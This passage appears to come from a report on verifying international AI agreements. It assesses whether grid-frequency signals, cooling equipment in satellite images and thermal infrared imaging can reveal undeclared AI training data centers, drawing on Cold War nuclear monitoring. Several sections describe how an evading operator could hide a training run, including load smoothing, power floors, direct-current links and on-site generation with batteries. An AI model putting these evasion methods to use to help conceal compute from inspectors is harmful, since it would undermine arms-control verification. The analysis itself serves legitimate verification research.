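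Reeves needed three months to understand the picture and two more to work out what it implied. By his own count he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports by visiting delegations, 11 by returned prisoners of war, and about 25 local photographs. Images from balloons that had drifted over the region showed where power lines cut through the forest. A Soviet anniversary book filled one gap by giving the length of a line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad and found that it ended at Verkh Neyvinsk, where the enrichment plant stood.

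In April 1959 he estimated the enrichment plant's supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. He estimated 150 MW, plus or minus 30 percent, for the plutonium reactor site at Kyshtym, and up to 100 MW for an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura. A U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites in July. Analysts concluded from the pictures that his figure for the enrichment plant was only about 10 percent too high. Clouds covered Kyshtym, so his estimate for that site, the closest in size to the 150 MW example, went unchecked.

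This result is the best evidence that outsiders can measure a secret load on another country's grid, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Reeves knew roughly where the plants were and only had to estimate how much power they used, whereas someone looking for an undeclared data center also has to find it. The enrichment plant was also very large for its time. At 1,000 MW, it used almost 9 TWh a year, nearly 4 percent of all Soviet electricity, which is about a hundred times the share that the 150 MW site would use in the United States today. The estimate's margin of error was 15 percent, or 150 MW, so it could not have revealed the 150 MW site if someone had connected it to Verkh Neyvinsk's power supply.

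Bukharin writes in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that in 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the Soviet diffusion plants. But its estimates of their efficiency were very uncertain, and so were its estimates of their output, which the CIA most wanted to know. American intelligence also missed the switch to centrifuges, which enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity. A pilot centrifuge plant had started at the Verkh Neyvinsk site in 1957, and according to Bukharin a full industrial plant was running there by 1964. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, writes that centrifuges were introduced from 1964 and fully took over in the early 1990s. In a 1964 estimate, American analysts argued that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely because the diffusion plants were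 so large.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that an inspector could use a data center's energy use to reasonably approximate how many calculations it has performed. The inspector would need to know which chips are inside, because Epoch AI's figures for Omaha imply a tenfold difference in computing per megawatt between the first building and the fifth.

### The rhythm of training

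The electrical evidence described so far cannot distinguish an AI cluster from other steady loads, but the power swings during training can, because thousands of chips change their power draw at the same moment. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains why this happens. Training consists of many short rounds in which every chip processes its share of the data at close to full power, then waits while all the chips exchange and combine their results. During the wait, a chip's power can fall nearly to its idle level. Longer dips occur when the system saves its progress. In measurements from a large training job on H100s, the swings were strongest between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second).

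*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) works out how large the swing could be for 100,000 H100s. Each chip drops from 700 watts to about 100. The power supplies are 90 percent efficient, so the grid sees a change of 667 watts per chip, or 66.7 MW in total. If the chips compute for 80 percent of each round, the strongest regular component of the swing has an amplitude of

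(2 × 66.7 MW / π) × sin(0.8π) ≈ 25 MW.

This is close to an upper limit, because in the model every chip stops at the same instant, while real training software overlaps some communication with computing. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also describes faster fluctuations, of 5 to 30 Hz, within the high-power phase.

Other industries also have loads that change suddenly. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that AI loads can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts in a second, and quotes a Texas reliability official who compared them to steel mills, with their "very fast, very large ramps". But the arc in a steel furnace flickers irregularly as the scrap melts, whereas a training job can repeat the same round of computation thousands of times, which would appear as a narrow peak in a frequency analysis. Cryptocurrency machines work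 independently of one another, and so do chips used to answer customers' questions, so neither should produce such a peak. A regular swing of many megawatts would therefore be good evidence of a large training run, if anyone could measure it.

### How far away a sensor could be

Voltage changes are largest near their source and fade with distance, so a voltage sensor would have to be on the same substation or a neighboring one. Frequency, however, can be measured from any wall socket, because all generators on a connected alternating-current grid are synchronized, at 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in China. A foreign embassy could record it without permission.

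Grid frequency changes when many data centers suddenly disconnect. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes how a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia caused six short voltage dips in 82 seconds on 10 July 2024. Nearby data centers switched to backup power, which removed about 1,500 MW of load from the grid. About 1,260 MW of that dropped off at the third dip, because many data centers have controls that disconnect them after three disturbances within a minute. The load stayed off the grid for hours. The frequency of the eastern grid rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle.

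In proportion, a single site drawing 195 MW would change the frequency by about 0.006 Hz if it disconnected. The eastern grid's frequency normally varies by more than that as power plants and demand adjust to each other, so nobody could identify one such disconnection by measuring the frequency at a wall socket.

The swings of a training run would be even smaller. If all the spinning generators on a grid are treated as one rigid mass, a regular change in load moves the frequency by roughly

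Δf = f₀ × ΔP / (4π × E × f),

where f₀ is the normal grid frequency, ΔP the amplitude of the swing, E the energy stored in the spinning machines and f the number of swings per second. Taking E as 1.5 million megawatt-seconds for the eastern United States, a 25 MW swing every two seconds would move the frequency by about 0.00016 Hz. With a swing every ten seconds the effect would be 0.0008 Hz. In a grid the size of Ireland's, with perhaps a fiftieth of the stored energy, the two-second swing would produce about 0.007 Hz.

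A long recording helps because random noise averages out, leaving any regular signal. A sensitive instrument could plausibly find a large, unsmoothed training run on a small grid, and perhaps on a big one if the swing matched one of the network's natural frequencies. Large grids have such frequencies below 1 Hz, at which generators in one region swing against those in another. Choukse and colleagues describe how a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation in January 2019 that stopped only after operators took the unit out of service. The source was about 200 MW, three times the 66.7 MW swing of the modeled cluster, so it was probably easier to detect. No one has published a case of finding an unknown data center this way.

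Even a clear peak in the frequency would show only that a training run was happening somewhere on the grid. To find the site, an observer would need many sensors and a good model of the network, and on the American or Chinese grid would also have to separate the signal from those of dozens of declared clusters. High-voltage direct-current links do not normally pass on frequency changes, so an observer who knew where they were could narrow the search. An evader could also use such a link to hide a site, because the site's power swings would not disturb the main grid's frequency in the same rhythm unless the link's controls passed them through.

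The grid operator is much better placed than a foreign embassy to find an undeclared load, because it can measure the flow at each substation and see which loads disconnect when the voltage dips. On 22 July 2026, a fault on another 230-kilovolt line in Virginia caused the largest such loss so far. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, 2,970 MW of data center load disconnected first. That raised the voltage, and a second group of data centers disconnected in response. The system's total load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW.

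This search method has two weaknesses. First, data centers of every kind react this way, and NERC (2026) separately reviewed cryptocurrency mines that drop their load in voltage dips. Even though NERC knew that the load lost in the 2024 event consisted entirely of data centers, it had to ask the owners why their sites had disconnected. Second, the behavior may become rarer. In July 2026 American regulators ordered NERC to write binding standards for computing loads, and PJM expects rules in 2027 on staying connected through brief disturbances. A data center that follows these rules would be harder to tell from a factory.

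### Smoothing the load

The swings are becoming harder to see for a similar reason. They can damage generators and disturb other customers, so utilities limit them, and operators have started to remove them. Choukse and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

- **Extra calculations.** Software gives the chips pointless arithmetic whenever their power falls. The paper's version, called Firefly, can keep them at full power and slows the training by less than 5 percent.
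- **A power floor.** Nvidia's GB200 chips can be set never to drop below a chosen level, up to 90 percent of their rated power. In a simulation with real training data, this setting raised energy use by 10.5 percent.
- **Storage in the racks.** Batteries or capacitors charge while the chips wait and discharge while they compute. This wastes little energy, but the equipment costs more and takes up space.

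None of these methods is perfect. The GB200's power floor still lets power vary by at least 20 percent of its rated value, because the chips also briefly exceed their rating. For 100,000 chips with the power of an H100, the swing at the grid would be about 16 MW instead of 67 MW. Smoothing slow swings, or the start and end of a job, takes far more energy storage than smoothing fast swings. But the methods can be combined, and Choukse and colleagues recommend using rack storage together with smoothing on the chips. Operators are already trying smoothing at scale. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a software smoother tested on a training cluster that spans a whole region.

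An evader therefore doesn't need special technology, and buying what they do need wouldn't look suspicious. Extra calculations and power floors increase the average load, so the site must obtain slightly more energy and remove more heat. The 10.5 percent increase in the simulation would add around 15 to 20 MW to the 150 MW example if it ran at full load. That is a small increase compared with the benefit of removing the one electrical sign that points to training.

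Frequency sensors also cannot detect a site that runs entirely on its own power plant. The operator of such a site has more reason to smooth its load, though, because a swing of 67 MW is about a third of what a 195 MW plant produces, and a few turbines cannot absorb it as a national grid can. The operator will probably install large batteries. Overhead images would show battery containers in the yard but not storage inside the racks.

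## Cooling equipment as a measure of computing capacity

An operator who smooths the electrical load or generates power on site still has to get rid of the heat. At 150 MW this takes a lot of cooling equipment, most of which must be exposed to outside air. Analysts can count this equipment in satellite images and estimate how much computing it could support.

### From the chip to the open air

An H100 turns 700 watts into heat on about eight square centimeters of silicon. In an air-cooled server, the heat spreads into a finned metal block and fans blow air through the fins. Denser systems such as Nvidia's GB200 use cold plates, hollow metal blocks that sit on the chips and carry flowing liquid. In most large data centers, the heat then passes into a loop of water that runs through the building.

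Water carries heat so well that the water pipes can run underground, leaving little to see. If the water warms by 15 degrees Celsius, 2.4 cubic meters a second can carry away all 150 MW. Air that warms by the same amount has to flow about 3,500 times as fast by volume, so the equipment that passes the heat to the air has to be large. A site on a river or the sea can discharge its heat into the water instead.

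The simplest outdoor equipment is a dry cooler, a big radiator with fans that blow air across pipes of warm water. It cannot make the water colder than the outside air, but an air-cooled chiller can because it adds compressors and a refrigerant, as in a refrigerator. From above, both look like long boxes with a grid of small fans.

A cooling tower sprays warm water over a honeycomb packing while a fan pulls air through, and the small part of the water that evaporates cools the rest. Towers often serve water-cooled chillers, which usually stand indoors, so satellite images show only part of the cooling plant. According to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, a tower's few large fans are distinct in high-resolution images, while the smaller fans on an air-cooled chiller are generally clear only when each pixel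 covers less than 30 centimeters of ground.

### Air and water for 150 MW

The flow of air through a dry cooler depends on how much heat each cubic meter can take up. Air has a density of about 1.2 kilograms per cubic meter, and warming a kilogram by one degree takes about 1,005 joules. For a 15-degree rise:

air flow = heat ÷ (density × specific heat × temperature rise)

= 150,000,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 15) ≈ 8,300 cubic meters per second.

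A typical fan on such equipment moves about 6 cubic meters of air a second, so the site needs about 1,400 of them. Epoch AI counted 24 fans on each air-cooled chiller at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Removing 150 MW of heat would take almost 60 chillers of that kind, and removing all 195 MW of facility power the same way would take about 75, plus spares. For 150 MW, the required airflow is 12,400 cubic meters a second if the air warms by 10 degrees, and half that if it warms by 20.

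For a cooling tower, the corresponding quantity is the heat that evaporation absorbs, about 2.4 million joules per kilogram of water:

evaporation = 150,000,000 ÷ 2,400,000 = 62.5 kilograms per second.

Over a day, that comes to about 5,400 cubic meters of water, roughly what 18,000 Americans use at home. Evaporation is a little lower in cool weather, when some of the heat warms the air instead. The operator also has to drain and replace some of the remaining water to keep salts from building up, so the site may take in a quarter more water than it evaporates.

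Warm, damp air carries off several times as much heat per cubic meter as warm, dry air, so cooling towers need far fewer fans. Epoch AI gives the example of a Google building in Omaha that has seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. This is about 15 MW per fan, so ten such fans could serve 150 MW. Towers leave less equipment visible, but they need a large water supply and give off visible plumes in cold weather.

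Newer chips reduce all these numbers. Epoch AI's projection for Omaha implies that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only 20 MW, which eight of the 24-fan units or two large tower fans could cool. Eight such chillers would not look unusual at a large hospital.

### Equipment at different sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten used manufacturers' designs and a US government survey of commercial buildings to work out when cooling equipment stops being distinctive. The table combines their findings with the numbers of large chillers and tower fans from the fan calculations above.

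| Heat load | Usual equipment | Appearance from above | Where else it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | Two to six small air-conditioning units | A 12-meter container with condensers beside it | 43 percent of US commercial buildings have similar units |
| 1 MW | A few air-cooled chillers | Long boxes on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 10 MW | Cooling towers with indoor chillers, or about four large air-cooled chillers | A group of towers, or a short row of boxes with fans | 43 percent of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a tower |
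| 100 MW | About seven large tower fans, or 40 large air-cooled chillers | Long rows beside the building or on its roof | Power stations, refineries, other data centers |

Only 3 percent of commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have a cooling tower. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square meters, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider an array of towers beside such a small building anomalous. This is a reasonable way to identify purpose-built sites, but it would not help find the same cluster inside a large old factory, where towers are common.

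Koopmanschap and Barten also expect a site of 10 MW or more to use cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, but some of the largest sites use neither. Abilene, with 824 MW of IT power, uses air-cooled chillers. Someone searching only for towers would miss it, although its rows of chillers are conspicuous.

### How Epoch AI gets from fans to chips

Before they buy a detailed image, Epoch AI's researchers generally use company announcements, news reports, social media posts and commercial databases to narrow the location to a site or at least a county. They then search the area in free images, which show cleared land and new buildings. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large clearing there and recognized the buildings as Amazon's because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by luck. While looking for part of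 Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

Cost is one reason to start a satellite search from a tip. FAS puts the price of commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Photographing all of China once would cost at least $140 million, and more at the resolution needed to count fans. Governments with their own satellites don't pay these prices, but they still have to choose which images their analysts examine first.

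To confirm that a building is a data center, Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. A warehouse may be just as large, but it has trucks and loading docks around its edges. The researchers then identify the type of cooling, count the units and their fans, and measure the diameter of the fans and the floor space of each unit. Statistical models fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products convert these measurements into cooling capacity. Two further formulas lead to the chips:

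IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead).

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computing equipment. The second formula converts megawatts to chips, the reverse of the conversion used in the 150 MW example.

### How far to trust the estimate

Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity may be as little as half its estimate or as much as double. The same unit can run at different operating points. An earlier version of the method, quoted by 404 Media, attributed the uncertainty to fan speed. A fan running at half speed moves half as much air but uses only about an eighth of the power, so some operators have good reason to install more fans than they need and run them slowly.

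In practice the errors seem smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. For Omaha, a permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW; the model's estimate was 210.5 MW. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, such as the power implied by a known number of chips, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. They expect 80 percent of their estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which is 107 to 210 MW for an estimate of 150 MW.

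The researchers adjusted the model after comparing it with the same reference data, so these checks are not fully independent. The largest error was higher before the adjustment. Even an accurate estimate of cooling capacity can give the wrong IT power. With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, the Omaha towers would imply 175 to 210 MW of computing equipment, but Epoch AI's entry for the campus gives 79 MW per building. If the towers belong to one of those buildings, Google installed more than twice the cooling that the present load needs, perhaps as a reserve. The entry also draws on regulatory filings, which an analyst would not have for a secret site.

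Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment distorts a capacity estimate more than misjudging fan speed. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. The estimate was too high because an evaporative tower rejects several times as much heat as a dry unit with the same fan area. Epoch AI caught the error because 1.5 GW was implausible for a building of that size. At Abilene, it had six sources for facility power, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

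Some buildings have no visible fans. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious cooling equipment outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's model does not cover it, though Epoch expects the design to become less viable as chips are packed more densely. Such a building still needs large openings for air. If air enters at 3 meters a second and warms by 15 degrees, removing 150 MW of heat takes about 2,800 square meters of intake openings and a similar area to let the air out. A camera directly overhead can miss openings in a wall, but one that looks from the side should see them.

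The last step, from power to chips, may be the weakest for an undeclared site. Epoch AI can fall back on which chips the owner was buying about three months before a building opened, but an analyst who doesn't know the owner can't. At the power per H100-equivalent that Epoch AI gives for the three existing Omaha buildings, 150 MW could supply anywhere from 75,000 to about 210,000 H100-equivalents. That range is wider than the one Epoch AI gives for 80 percent of its power estimates, and it adds to the uncertainty in the power estimate itself.

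Epoch AI's coverage of the world's AI computing has grown from an estimated 15 percent in November 2025 to 46 percent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But nearly all the sites it has found belong to companies that announced them, applied for permits or attracted press coverage, so the 46 percent is a poor guide to how many secret sites the same method would find.

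### Searching without a tip

Software could examine far more images than people can. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published *Data Center Classifier*, a program that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in his sample above 10 MW but missed all four below that size, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

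This test is the main basis for the claim that satellites reliably reveal data centers of 10 MW or more, but it supports a much weaker conclusion. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results don't show where in that gap detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't give the number of sites above 10 MW, and finding every one is weak evidence if there were few. Even if Clymer had tested 30 and found them all, the true detection rate could be as low as 90 percent. The sites were also not disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

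They also do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers, which matters more in a search of a whole country. The United States has almost six million commercial buildings. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have about 6,000 false alarms to check, several times the estimated number of large data centers in the world. They could rule out many by looking for generators and a substation, but each check would take some time.

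Models in a newer benchmark did much worse than Clymer's classifier, which had a perfect record above 10 MW. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tested several large models, pretrained on images, on recognizing types of infrastructure from satellite data. The best had an F1 score of 0.51 on data centers. F1 combines the share of real data centers a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, so a model that found half of the data centers and was right in half of its detections would score 0.5. No model reached 0.2 on transmission substations, which analysts also look for. The test trained only a simple final layer for each model, so a purpose-built detector might do much better.

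People do better partly because they know what a particular company builds. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used satellite and aerial images to confirm sites from existing databases, and found that standard designs and campus layouts made this possible. Even then, some addresses led to the wrong building on a campus, and some data centers were too new to appear in the images. If a government built one secret site to its own design, analysts would have no known example to compare it with.

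### Ajman and Memphis

The two case studies in FAS's guide use images for the easier task of checking what a company has said about a known site. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW facility in Ajman with 20 halls of 5 MW each. It said work had begun, and a satellite image from the day before the announcement confirmed this. An image from May showed two fenced construction yards at the site, but nothing in them showed that they were for a data center.

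In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April, less than three weeks earlier, shows unfinished foundations, and the metal framework seems to have neared completion only around August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also first promised that the facility would operate by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it said the first phase would be completed in December 2026.

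The images of Ajman are most informative about the pace of construction. They can also record features that are later hidden, since foundations may show where rows of racks will stand before the roof covers them. An analyst who finds a suspicious building after the roof is on can check older images for these features, if a satellite photographed the site at the right time and without clouds.

The second study concerns Colossus, xAI's first data center in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI used this equipment to estimate the site's capacity at about 200 to 500 MW, consistent with the published figure of 300 MW. The range is too wide for an inspector's purposes. If xAI had added the 150 MW example to the site without declaring it, the total of 450 MW would still have been within that range.

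The substations allowed a better estimate. The local utility had published an image that labeled one as 8 MW and another as 150 MW. A third looked about as large as the 150 MW substation, so the FAS author inferred that it could supply about the same amount. The utility's announcement of another 150 MW for the site supported this. But the inference depended on the utility's label, and FAS warns that a substation near a data center may serve other customers. The author had also worked on Epoch AI's images of Colossus, so the study isn't an independent test of Epoch AI's method.

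FAS is more cautious than Koopmanschap and Barten about finding unknown sites. It judges that ordinary satellite images are not well suited to identifying even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because FAS worked with commercial images and public records, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten have in mind a dedicated search that combines several methods and uses satellites as a first filter.

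### Capacity, use and purpose

Cooling equipment shows how much heat an operator has prepared to remove, though some of the equipment may not be in use yet. In the images for Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner*, 17 cooling units stand on the roof of a building whose shell is still under construction. Even at finished sites, the average power draw is typically well below capacity. An ordinary image doesn't show how fast the fans are turning, so analysts need temperature measurements or electricity data to tell a busy site from an idle one.

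Cooling equipment also doesn't show who is using the computers. AI companies rent much of their computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret terms. Even for Omaha, where Google owns the chips, Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of them as speculative. Under a treaty, the user's identity could matter as much as the site's capacity in megawatts, because a state might declare a building as a commercial cloud service and let a military laboratory use part of it.

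Scher and Thiergart think that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, and may not always distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, though cooling could help identify data centers. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) used a statistical model to try to identify AI data centers from public information about each facility's infrastructure. The researchers had few confirmed AI sites to train the model on and could not assume that the other sites did no AI work. When they tested it on companies left out of the training data, the sites it selected had known evidence of AI more often than the average site. They therefore treat the model as a way to screen sites, not as proof of what a site does. An inspectorate could use such a model to decide which declared data centers to visit first, but it would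 need public disclosures that a closed state does not make.

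## Seeing heat from above: thermal infrared imaging

An ordinary satellite image shows how much cooling equipment a site has, but not whether the equipment is running. An analyst can often tell from a thermal infrared image, which records the radiation that surfaces emit because they are warm. Arms control researchers have used such images for decades to check on reactors and uranium enrichment plants whose locations they already knew, which is a different task from finding an unknown data center.

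### What the sensor records

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and a warmer one emits more. The power per square meter is

S = εσT⁴,

where T is the absolute temperature in kelvins and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, compares the surface with a perfect emitter at the same temperature, for which ε is 1. Near 27 degrees Celsius, each extra degree adds about 6 watts per square meter.

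Objects below 100 degrees emit mostly at wavelengths longer than 8 micrometers. Most thermal satellites use the band between 8 and 14 micrometers because the atmosphere lets much of that radiation through. To obtain a temperature, analysts correct for what the air absorbs and emits, and then for the emissivity of the surface. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, calculate that a 1.3 percent difference in emissivity between a roof and its surroundings looks like a temperature difference of 1 degree. By their formula, if painted metal with an emissivity of 0.90 were 10 degrees warmer than the ground around it, with an emissivity of 0.97, it would appear only 4 degrees warmer without a correction for emissivity.

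Even an accurate surface temperature doesn't measure heat flow. Suppose the cooling equipment for the 150 MW example covers 1,600 square meters, about the area of fifty or sixty large chillers side by side, and is 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings. It would emit about 96 kW more radiation than the same area of ground, less than a thousandth of the heat it rejects. Almost all the rest leaves in moving air.

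Thermal sensors barely register the warm, dry air above a chiller. Gas molecules emit only at certain wavelengths, and the same gases higher in the atmosphere absorb most of that radiation before it reaches space. Water droplets emit across the whole thermal infrared band, so the white cloud above a cooling tower does appear in a thermal image.

An analyst has to infer the heat flow from the temperature of coils, fan housings and roofs, which also depends on airflow and weather. If an operator doubles the airflow, the air warms half as much, so the equipment looks cooler while rejecting the same heat. Wind cools a roof and sunshine heats it. On a hot afternoon, a working cooling tower may be colder than the parking lot beside it.

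### A warm array in a large pixel

A thermal sensor records one average value for each pixel. A pixel 100 meters wide covers 10,000 square meters, so the 1,600 square meter array fills 16 percent of it. If the array is 10 degrees warmer than everything else in the pixel and has the same emissivity, the pixel warms by

10 × 1,600 ÷ 10,000 = 1.6 degrees.

This assumes the whole array falls inside one pixel. If it lies across the corner where four pixels meet, each warms by only 0.4 degrees. With the painted metal described above, an array inside one pixel would warm that pixel by about 0.6 degrees.

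A sensor with pixels 3.5 meters wide divides the same array into about 130 pixels. Most of them cover only cooling equipment, so they show close to the full 10 degrees. An analyst can make out the rows and perhaps see which are running.

The 20 MW cluster that newer chips would allow needs only about 210 square meters of similar equipment. This would warm a 100-meter pixel by 0.2 degrees, too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation between a field and a gravel yard. In an image with 3.5-meter pixels, the equipment would fill about 17 of them. An analyst who knew where to look could probably see it, but many ordinary buildings have a warm patch of that size on the roof.

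### Landsat, ECOSTRESS and HotSat-2

Governments own the coarse sensors and publish the images for free. Landsat 8 and 9 are American satellites that photograph nearly all the world's land on a fixed schedule. ECOSTRESS is a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, built mainly to study how plants use water. The sharpest commercial images come from SatVu, a British company.

| Sensor | Pixel width | Wavelengths | Repeat images | Time of day |
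|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 10.6 to 12.5 micrometers | Every 8 days with both satellites | Mid-morning, with some night images |
| ECOSTRESS | About 70 m | 8 to 12.5 micrometers | Every few days, at irregular intervals | Varies with the station's orbit |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | 3.7 to 5 micrometers | On request, from one satellite | Around noon and midnight |

Resolution is worse in the infrared than in visible light because a telescope's sharpness depends on its width divided by the wavelength. Thermal wavelengths are about 20 times longer than visible ones, so an equally sharp thermal image needs a telescope about 20 times wider. SatVu partly avoids this by using mid-wave infrared, at less than half of Landsat's thermal wavelength.

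This choice also affects which parts of a site stand out. A surface at ordinary outdoor temperatures emits only about 1 percent of its radiation in HotSat-2's band, compared with more than a third between 8 and 14 micrometers. Hot metal is much brighter than the ground in HotSat-2's band. At 4.3 micrometers, metal at 400 degrees is roughly 500 times as bright as the ground, compared with about 13 times at Landsat's wavelengths. HotSat-2 should therefore be very good at showing whether gas turbines are running, as the thermal flights over Memphis did from much closer. Cooling equipment only a few degrees warmer than its surroundings is harder to detect, especially by day, when reflected sunlight adds to the reading. Having a single band also makes it hard to correct for the atmosphere, which matters most when measuring sea temperature.

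Clouds block all three sensors. If two passes in three were cloudy, Landsat would provide one clear image about every 24 days, or three or four during a three-month training run. No infrared camera can form an image of the ground through thick cloud, and one satellite cannot watch a site continuously, although SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises investors oversight that works "24/7, regardless of weather".

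The company's record in orbit is also short. Its first satellite worked only from June to December 2023, according to *About HotSat-1* by the European Space Agency (ESA). The second launched on 30 March 2026 and was operational by July, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* entry for HotSat-2. Payload's *SatVu positions thermal imaging as the missing EO layer* reports that SatVu planned to launch a third in 2026 and eventually wants ten, which could offer up to 20 visits a day. Other companies are entering the market, including Germany's constellr, which launched two thermal satellites in 2025, according to ESA's *constellr Overview*.

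SatVu says its images can show when a data center goes live, often days or weeks before a public announcement, and which substations and cooling units are under load. The first claim is physically plausible for a large site with outdoor equipment. SatVu illustrates these claims with an image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, but one image of a known mine doesn't show how often conclusions drawn from such images would be wrong. A proper test would compare thermal images of many data centers, including some idle ones, with their metered power.

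SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents the first images from HotSat-2, which show three energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia. The satellite photographed the Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. That supports the case for timely monitoring, but all three were known sites that the company had chosen in advance.

### Enrichment plants and reactors

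The nuclear studies offer better evidence, because their authors worked out how large a source has to be. Zhang and von Hippel wanted to know whether satellites could confirm that a country had stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium. For a warm object smaller than a pixel, they express the condition for detection as

A × (T − T_b) ≥ A_p × ΔT_min,

where A is the object's area, T − T_b its excess temperature over the background, A_p the area of the pixel and ΔT_min the smallest difference that the sensor can distinguish. The right-hand side was 7,000 to 14,000 square meter-degrees for Landsat 5, 2,000 to 4,000 for Landsat 7 and about 1,600 for ASTER, a sensor with 90-meter pixels that was new in 2000. The 1,600 square meter array has a value of 16,000, so it would exceed all three thresholds if it fell inside a single pixel. The instruments on Landsat 8 and 9 are more sensitive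 still, and uneven ground is now usually a bigger problem than noise in the sensor.

The closest match to the 150 MW example is a single cooling tower at the Soviet plutonium site of Tomsk-7. Zhang and von Hippel estimate that each tower rejected about 200 to 250 MW. On a mild day of medium humidity, air would leave the tower about 14.5 degrees warmer than it entered. Even if the visible cloud covered only the area of the tower's mouth, about 700 square meters, the temperature difference multiplied by the area would be around 10,000. Landsat 7 and ASTER should detect that, and Landsat 5 might.

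The cloud is often much larger. Calculations for Tomsk-7 show it extending 50 to 500 meters downwind at 20 degrees and 80 percent humidity, depending on turbulence, and 20 to 200 meters at 50 percent humidity. It can stretch for kilometers in cold, damp weather but may be almost invisible in desert air. Zhang and von Hippel thought satellites would have difficulty confirming a shutdown at Israel's Dimona reactor, which has a small cooling tower in a dry climate. An observer who sees no cloud over a tower therefore needs to know the weather before concluding that the tower is off.

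Their main thermal example is the gaseous diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. It typically drew about 1,000 MW, and its three process buildings each covered more than 11 hectares. In a Landsat 5 image from March 1994, the roofs are clearly warmer than the surroundings. In an image from February 1991, they are much less distinct, probably because of a strong wind, but clouds from the cooling towers show that the plant was running. The images came from Adam Bernstein, who published his own study of the plant, *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites* (2001).

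Smaller plants gave much less certain results. China's diffusion plant at Lanzhou used an estimated 86 MW in a building 60 meters wide, but a Landsat 5 image from February 1989 showed no sign of heat. Zhang and von Hippel could not say whether the plant was off or the sensor was too coarse to detect it. A Dutch centrifuge plant at Almelo also left no convincing trace in 1992, although its building was about the size of a pixel. Their figures for the plant's output and energy use imply that it drew between 2 and 7 MW.

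A data center would probably have a cooler roof than Portsmouth, even if it used more power per square meter. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures of 10 MW in 2,000 square meters give 5 kW per square meter, about twice the density at Portsmouth. But a diffusion plant keeps its uranium gas above about 70 degrees, and Portsmouth vented hot air through the roof. A data center keeps its halls cool enough for people to work in, and it carries the heat to outdoor equipment, which is where an analyst should look. The nuclear results therefore apply better to cooling towers than to buildings.

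Zhang and von Hippel also studied declared plants whose owners had no particular reason to disguise them. In a companion report, *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants Are Not Operating*, they state that their conclusion holds only "in the absence of significant concealment efforts".

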